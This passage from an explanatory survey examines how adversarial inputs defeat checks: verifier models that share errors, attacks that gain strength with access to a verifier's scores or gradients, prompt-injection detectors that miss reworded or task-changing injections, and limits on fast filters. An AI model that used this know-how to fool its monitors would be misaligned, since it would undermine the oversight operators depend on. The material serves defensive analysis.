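with probability at least 1 − δ. The number d, called the VC dimension, measures how flexible the type of rule is. It is the largest number of points that such rules can label in every possible way, and for intervals it is 2. With δ = 1%, the bound is 22% for 1,000 examples, 7.6% for 10,000 and 0.9% for a million. The operator can trade one kind of mistake for the other, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reduce the total much faster than √(d/n) in general.

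The guarantee depends mainly on the assumption that the correct rule is of the type the learner considers and stays the same after training. Without it, the correct rule might not be among the candidates in step 2, and their agreement would be little evidence that they are right. If the best available rule is wrong 2% of the time, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and rejections both stay below 5%. The algorithm also needs a way to find the best-fitting classifier, which is hard for many types of rule.

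The bound is also of little use for large neural networks. For a network with a VC dimension of one million, reducing the bound to 10% would take about 6.7 billion labelled examples and as many test inputs. Even a bound of 0.9% allows up to 9,000 errors in a million inputs, and the single fraudulent invoice that a supplier needs to get through could easily be among them.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. They found one misread example of each of eight letters and made 3,000 copies of each example, slightly altering one pixel per copy. SelectiveNet, the network with a built-in output for rejecting inputs, misread all the copies. The method trained a second classifier to tell the training examples from the test batch and rejected inputs that clearly belonged to the batch. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters.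 An attacker who sent 24,000 different misread letters would have been harder to catch this way.

Later work handles inputs that arrive one at a time instead of in a batch. In a method by Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty (2023), an attacker can insert any number of inputs, and the learner may abstain but is penalized for abstaining only on ordinary inputs. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects parts of the original argument and extends the approach to noisy labels for simple threshold rules. However, the learner is told the correct label after each input, which is an independent check, though it comes too late to help with that input.

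The table sets out what each guarantee needs.

| Guarantee | Assumption | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing: the label is the same everywhere within R | The attacker can't predict the noise | Thousands of readings per image and lower accuracy | Whether the original was read correctly, and changes larger than R |
| Margin rule: catches every change of label within ε | A known limit on how fast the logits change | A restricted network and false alarms | Originals that were already misread |
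| Confidence limit: a foreign image stays below the gate | The attacker starts from a foreign image already checked and stays within ε | Special training | Other foreign images, and familiar images that are misread |
| Robust prediction set: contains the right label at a stated rate | Originals come from the calibration source and changes stay within ε | Larger sets | Which label is right, and originals picked by the attacker |
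| Rejectron: few errors and few ordinary inputs rejected | The correct rule is of the type considered and doesn't change | Large amounts of data and a delay to collect the batch | Any single input |

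## What a second checker adds and how independent it must be

Rejectron can keep errors rare across a batch, but a company about to pay one invoice needs to know about that invoice. The usual remedy is to have something else check the reading. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the chance that a wrong answer still gets through:

P(wrong answer accepted) = P(system is wrong) × P(checker accepts | system is wrong)

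Suppose a model misreads 10% of invoices. A checker that accepts 20% of those misreadings cuts the error rate to 2%. If the same details mislead the checker and it accepts 90% of the misreadings, the rate is still 9%. The checker's overall accuracy doesn't show which case applies, since a checker that approved everything would be right 90% of the time.

### A second model that reads the same input

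The easiest checker to add is another language model, but different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

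Voting doesn't remove errors that models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Three leading models judged whether work met a list of requirements, and the cases they got wrong overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. This is compatible with the findings of Kim and colleagues, who measured how often models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong at once. Tempting wrong options in a multiple-choice test may also lead models to the same mistake.

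A different model is usually a better checker than the one that gave the answer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without revealing which model had written each one. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. A more expensive checker isn't always better, however. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), an expensive judge praised a bug in a task that it could solve only one time in three. A cheaper judge, which solved the task every time, was not fooled by the same trick.

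These studies concern accidental errors. An attacker isn't limited to the average overlap between two models' errors and can look for inputs that mislead both. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) lists four ways in which a reviewer can be independent: it hasn't seen the conversation that produced the work, doesn't remember earlier reviews, isn't subordinate to the first model, and is a different model. A reviewer could meet all four conditions and still read the supplier's false line about the finance director's approval.

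### What the attacker can reach

Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured how much protection a separate model gives as an attacker gains access to that model. They paired the four models from their earlier experiments in twelve ways. In each pair, one model answered questions about pictures and the other, the verifier, saw the picture, the question and the answer, and gave a score for whether the answer was right. As before, the attacker could alter the picture but not the answer, and knew which answers were right.

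The table shows the verifier's average AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones. For nine of the pairs, the researchers could compute the verifier's gradients exactly.

| Attacker's access to the verifier | All 12 pairs | Nine pairs with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 | 0.688 |
| No access | 0.571 | 0.589 |
| Decisions only | 0.601 | 0.620 |
| Scores | 0.480 | 0.496 |
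| Gradients | 0.287 | 0.223 |

With no access to the verifier, the attacker targeted the answering model and hoped the altered picture would also mislead the verifier, which it did only slightly. On the same pictures, the answering model's own internal score had an AUROC of about 0.05, so moving the check to a separate model made a large difference. The verifier was mediocre even without an attack, though. Its AUROC of 0.655 was lower than the typical result for scores read from inside the answering models.

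The two rows come from different methods, and the difference between them is within the margin of error for each pair, so they are only weak evidence that an attacker does worse with access to decisions than with no access. The no-access test was also unusually harsh because it used the verifier's scores to choose the most damaging result from the clean and altered pictures, which an attacker with no access couldn't do.

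The verifier's performance drops clearly when the attacker can see its scores, because the attacker can then tell whether each small change to the picture is working. With gradients, the attacker can also tell which change to make next. The verifier then does about as badly as the scores inside the answering model. The average of 0.287 over all pairs understates the damage, because on three pairs the attack used an inexact copy of how the verifier prepares pictures, and on one of these it barely moved the score. Two of the three verifiers were also at or below chance before any attack.

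The result follows because a verifier computes its score from the attacker's pixels, just as the model computes its own confidence. Using a separate model changes only how much the attacker knows about the calculation. Even an attacker who knows nothing about the verifier can try a picture built to transfer between models, like the one that misled six commercial systems. Khanmohammadi and colleagues didn't test their verifiers against that kind of attack.

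An operator can still make the attack harder by hiding the verifier's scores and limiting repeated submissions, provided the attacker can't obtain a copy of the verifier. When the attacker saw only the verifier's decisions and had a fixed number of queries, it could change the verdict on only about half of the pictures, because the rest started too far from the verifier's threshold. The strongest verifier also took more queries to fool, with a median of 132 before the first changed verdict, compared with 52 to 63 for weaker ones.

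### Detectors built to catch injected text

A company could instead use a classifier trained specifically to recognize prompt injection. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three publicly available ones, setting each detector's threshold so that 1% of ordinary prompts raised an alarm. Biswas then measured how sure the detectors were when they missed an attack:

S = average of (1 − p) over the missed attacks

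Here p is the probability the detector assigns to the input being an attack. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, but S was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it. The detectors did well on familiar jailbreak prompts. They did worst on documents with an added instruction that changed the model's task without looking harmful, missing 69%, 69% and 97% of them.

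S is high partly because the thresholds were low. They were between 0.004 and 0.028, and any missed attack must score below the threshold, so S could not fall below 0.972. But Biswas also found that missed attacks typically scored well below the threshold. Sending uncertain cases to a person wouldn't catch these attacks, because the detector rates them as almost certainly safe.

An ordinary calibration test can hide a detector's confident misses. One detector had a calibration error of 6% over 838 inputs, but 91% on the 60 attacks among them. If a detector confidently misses m attacks among N inputs, those misses can add at most m/N to the overall calibration error, which is very little when attacks are rare.

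Biswas also had a language model reword 91 injections to look harmless to two of the detectors. After rewording, 15% of the injections got past one detector and still worked on a small language model, and 16% to 17% got past the other and still worked. The 95% intervals run from about 9% to 24%. Rewording made the injections much harder to detect but also less effective. In Biswas's larger set, 23% and 29% of injections got past the same detectors and worked without rewording. An attacker could use whichever version works better, so the lower rates after rewording are not reassuring.

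A general language model prompted to spot injections missed fewer attacks hidden in ordinary prompts than any of the three detectors did. But the model can follow instructions, so an attacker can address it directly. Adding a short note addressed to the model raised its miss rate from 71% to 81%.

### A filter much faster than the model it guards

Better training might fix these particular detectors, but fast filters also have a theoretical limit. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter that reads each prompt before the model does and must reject harmful prompts while letting innocent ones through. They prove that for some models, no filter can do this reliably if it runs much faster than the model. An attacker can efficiently produce harmful prompts that no such filter can practically distinguish from innocent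 ones, but that the model interprets correctly and acts on.

The proof assumes that innocent prompts are varied, since a filter could otherwise keep a short list of acceptable ones. The filter's developers may query the model during training, but the filter can't use the model's parameters or activations when it judges a prompt. The proof also relies on time-lock puzzles, which are encrypted messages that are quick to create but can't be read without a long calculation.

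"Much faster" here means that if the model needs about t steps, the filter's running time must grow more slowly than t^ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the model took a million steps, the filter would be limited to about a thousand. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a filter that always takes, for example, a tenth as long as the model. Ball and colleagues argue that filters need to use less computation than the models they guard, because an operator with an equally capable, trustworthy filter could use it in place of the model.

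The theorem shows that such models exist, but the one in the proof is specially built, so it doesn't show that any commercial model behaves this way. It also concerns harmful prompts rather than misreadings, and the model in the proof reads its prompts correctly. Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's judgment can't be separated from its intelligence, which is more than an existence proof can establish.

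The result limits a cheap outside filter more directly than it limits a model's check on itself. By the time the model acts on a harmful prompt, it has done the long calculation that the filter couldn't afford. A check that runs at that point, with access to the result, has information the filter lacked. The theorem leaves room for such a check but gives no reason to think that it would work. (Ball and colleagues also prove a limit for filters that read the model's output, including filters slower than the model, in a setting where harm is itself hard to recognize.)

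### Keys and random numbers the attacker doesn't have

A company can avoid this contest over computing power with a check that depends on a secret. Suppose the finance director signs every approval with a secret key, and the payment system accepts only signed approvals. The supplier can still write that the director approved the invoice on Monday, but can't produce the signature, so the system will reject the claim however convincing it looks.

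A signature works unusually well here because the question is whether the director approved the invoice, and proof that the approval came from the director's key is nearly proof of that. The signature has to cover the invoice number and amount, or the supplier could attach a genuine approval to a different invoice. Even then, it proves only where the approval came from, not that the goods arrived or that the director wasn't deceived.

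Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue that authentication isn't enough to protect systems such as power grids and water networks, because insiders may have valid credentials and an attacker can interfere with the physical process itself. For example, if someone holds a lighter under a thermometer, it will send a correctly signed but misleading temperature.

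An attacker may also record a signed message and send it again later. To prevent this, the operator can send the sensor a new random number and require a signature on the number and the reading together. If the number has 64 random bits, the chance that one old recording contains the same number is about 1 in 18 billion billion, so a valid reply also shows that the reading is recent.

Hidden randomness protects less well when the attacker doesn't have to match a particular random choice. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried adding random noise to pictures before computing a confidence score. Against a transferred attack, the score's AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.78. They then built pictures that worked on average over many random draws, without needing to know which noise the system would use, and the AUROC fell to between 0.10 and 0.20.

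### Counting sensors

An operator can also add evidence by measuring the same thing with more than one instrument. Suppose a cold store must stay below 5 °C, and an attacker makes its only thermometer read 3 °C when the true temperature is 12 °C. The operator can't tell from the reading that it is false. With a second thermometer that the attacker can't reach, the readings are 3 and 12, so the operator knows something is wrong but not which thermometer to believe. With a third, the readings are 3, 12 and 12. If at most one is false, the temperature must be 12 °C.

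For exact thermometers that all measure the same temperature, the limits are as follows.

| Thermometers | Most false ones that the operator can always notice | Most false ones that the operator can always outvote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

The row for three thermometers has the same limits as the three-digit code described earlier. *On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) proves a general version for sensors that each measure only part of a system. As with such codes, the operator can correct any q false sensors exactly when the operator can detect any 2q.

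Detecting a false reading and correcting it require different assumptions about the attacker. If two of the three thermometers might be false, readings of 3, 3 and 12 still reveal a problem, but a majority vote could give the attacker's answer, so the operator can only keep both possibilities open. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) develops this approach by computing a set of possible states guaranteed to include the true one as long as at least one sensor is uncompromised and the system has enough redundancy.

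Real thermometers also disagree slightly without an attack. If each is accurate to within half a degree, two honest readings can differ by up to one degree, so the operator should raise an alarm only when the gap is larger. An attacker who controls one thermometer can report a value one degree from the honest reading without raising the alarm, which can put the average of the two one degree off the true temperature. Lee and colleagues prove a similar bound more generally, showing that if a false reading deviates little enough to pass as noise, the resulting error is also limited.

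The protection that multiple sensors give depends on how many of them an attacker would have to compromise separately. For example, three thermometers connected to the same hacked computer give no more protection than one.

### Attacks that look like normal operation

Redundant sensors help because a false reading has to agree with the honest ones. When the attacker can make everything agree, detection becomes impossible. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove this for linear systems, in which the effects of separate causes simply add up. An attack is undetectable if and only if, for some starting states x₁ and x₂,

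readings from x₁ with the attack = readings from x₂ without an attack

at every moment the monitor checks. A monitor could flag these readings only by also raising an alarm when the same readings occurred in normal operation.

Suppose a thief drains a reservoir, lowering its level by 10 cm an hour, and raises the reported level by the same amount. The reading stays at 5 metres, as it would if no water had been taken. Pasqualetti and colleagues designed an undetectable theft of this kind for a model of a water network. The gap between the readings and reality can keep growing. *Cyber-Physical Security of Vehicles* (2024) reports that, under certain conditions, an attacker can push a vehicle's sideways motion increasingly far from normal while its sensor readings match those of a vehicle that isn't under attack.

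A monitor that follows the readings over time is much harder to fool than one that checks each moment separately. It can flag a tank level that falls from 5 metres to 4 with every valve closed, even though 4 metres may be a normal level. Outside information narrows the attacker's options further, because the attacker has to match it as well as the readings. *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* (2015) studies this for monitors that have some information about the system's initial state.

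A secret test signal helps against some attacks. If the operator briefly changes the pump speed at random times, readings that a thief replays from yesterday won't show the response. But the thief can instead leave the real response in place and add a false signal to it. In a linear system, the test's effect is added to whatever the readings would have been without the test. If those readings already looked normal with the false signal included, the test doesn't expose the attack, so the thief doesn't need to know the test signal. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that test signals therefore don't reduce the set of undetectable attacks, at least for an attacker who knows exactly how the system works.

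Altered photographs may still be detectable despite this result, because the altered panda picture contains most of the original panda and an ordinary photograph of a gibbon is unlikely to match it pixel for pixel. But an honest supplier could send exactly the same document as the fraudulent invoice if the director really had approved it on Monday, so a check that reads only the invoice must give the same verdict in both cases. A checker could distinguish them by phoning the director.
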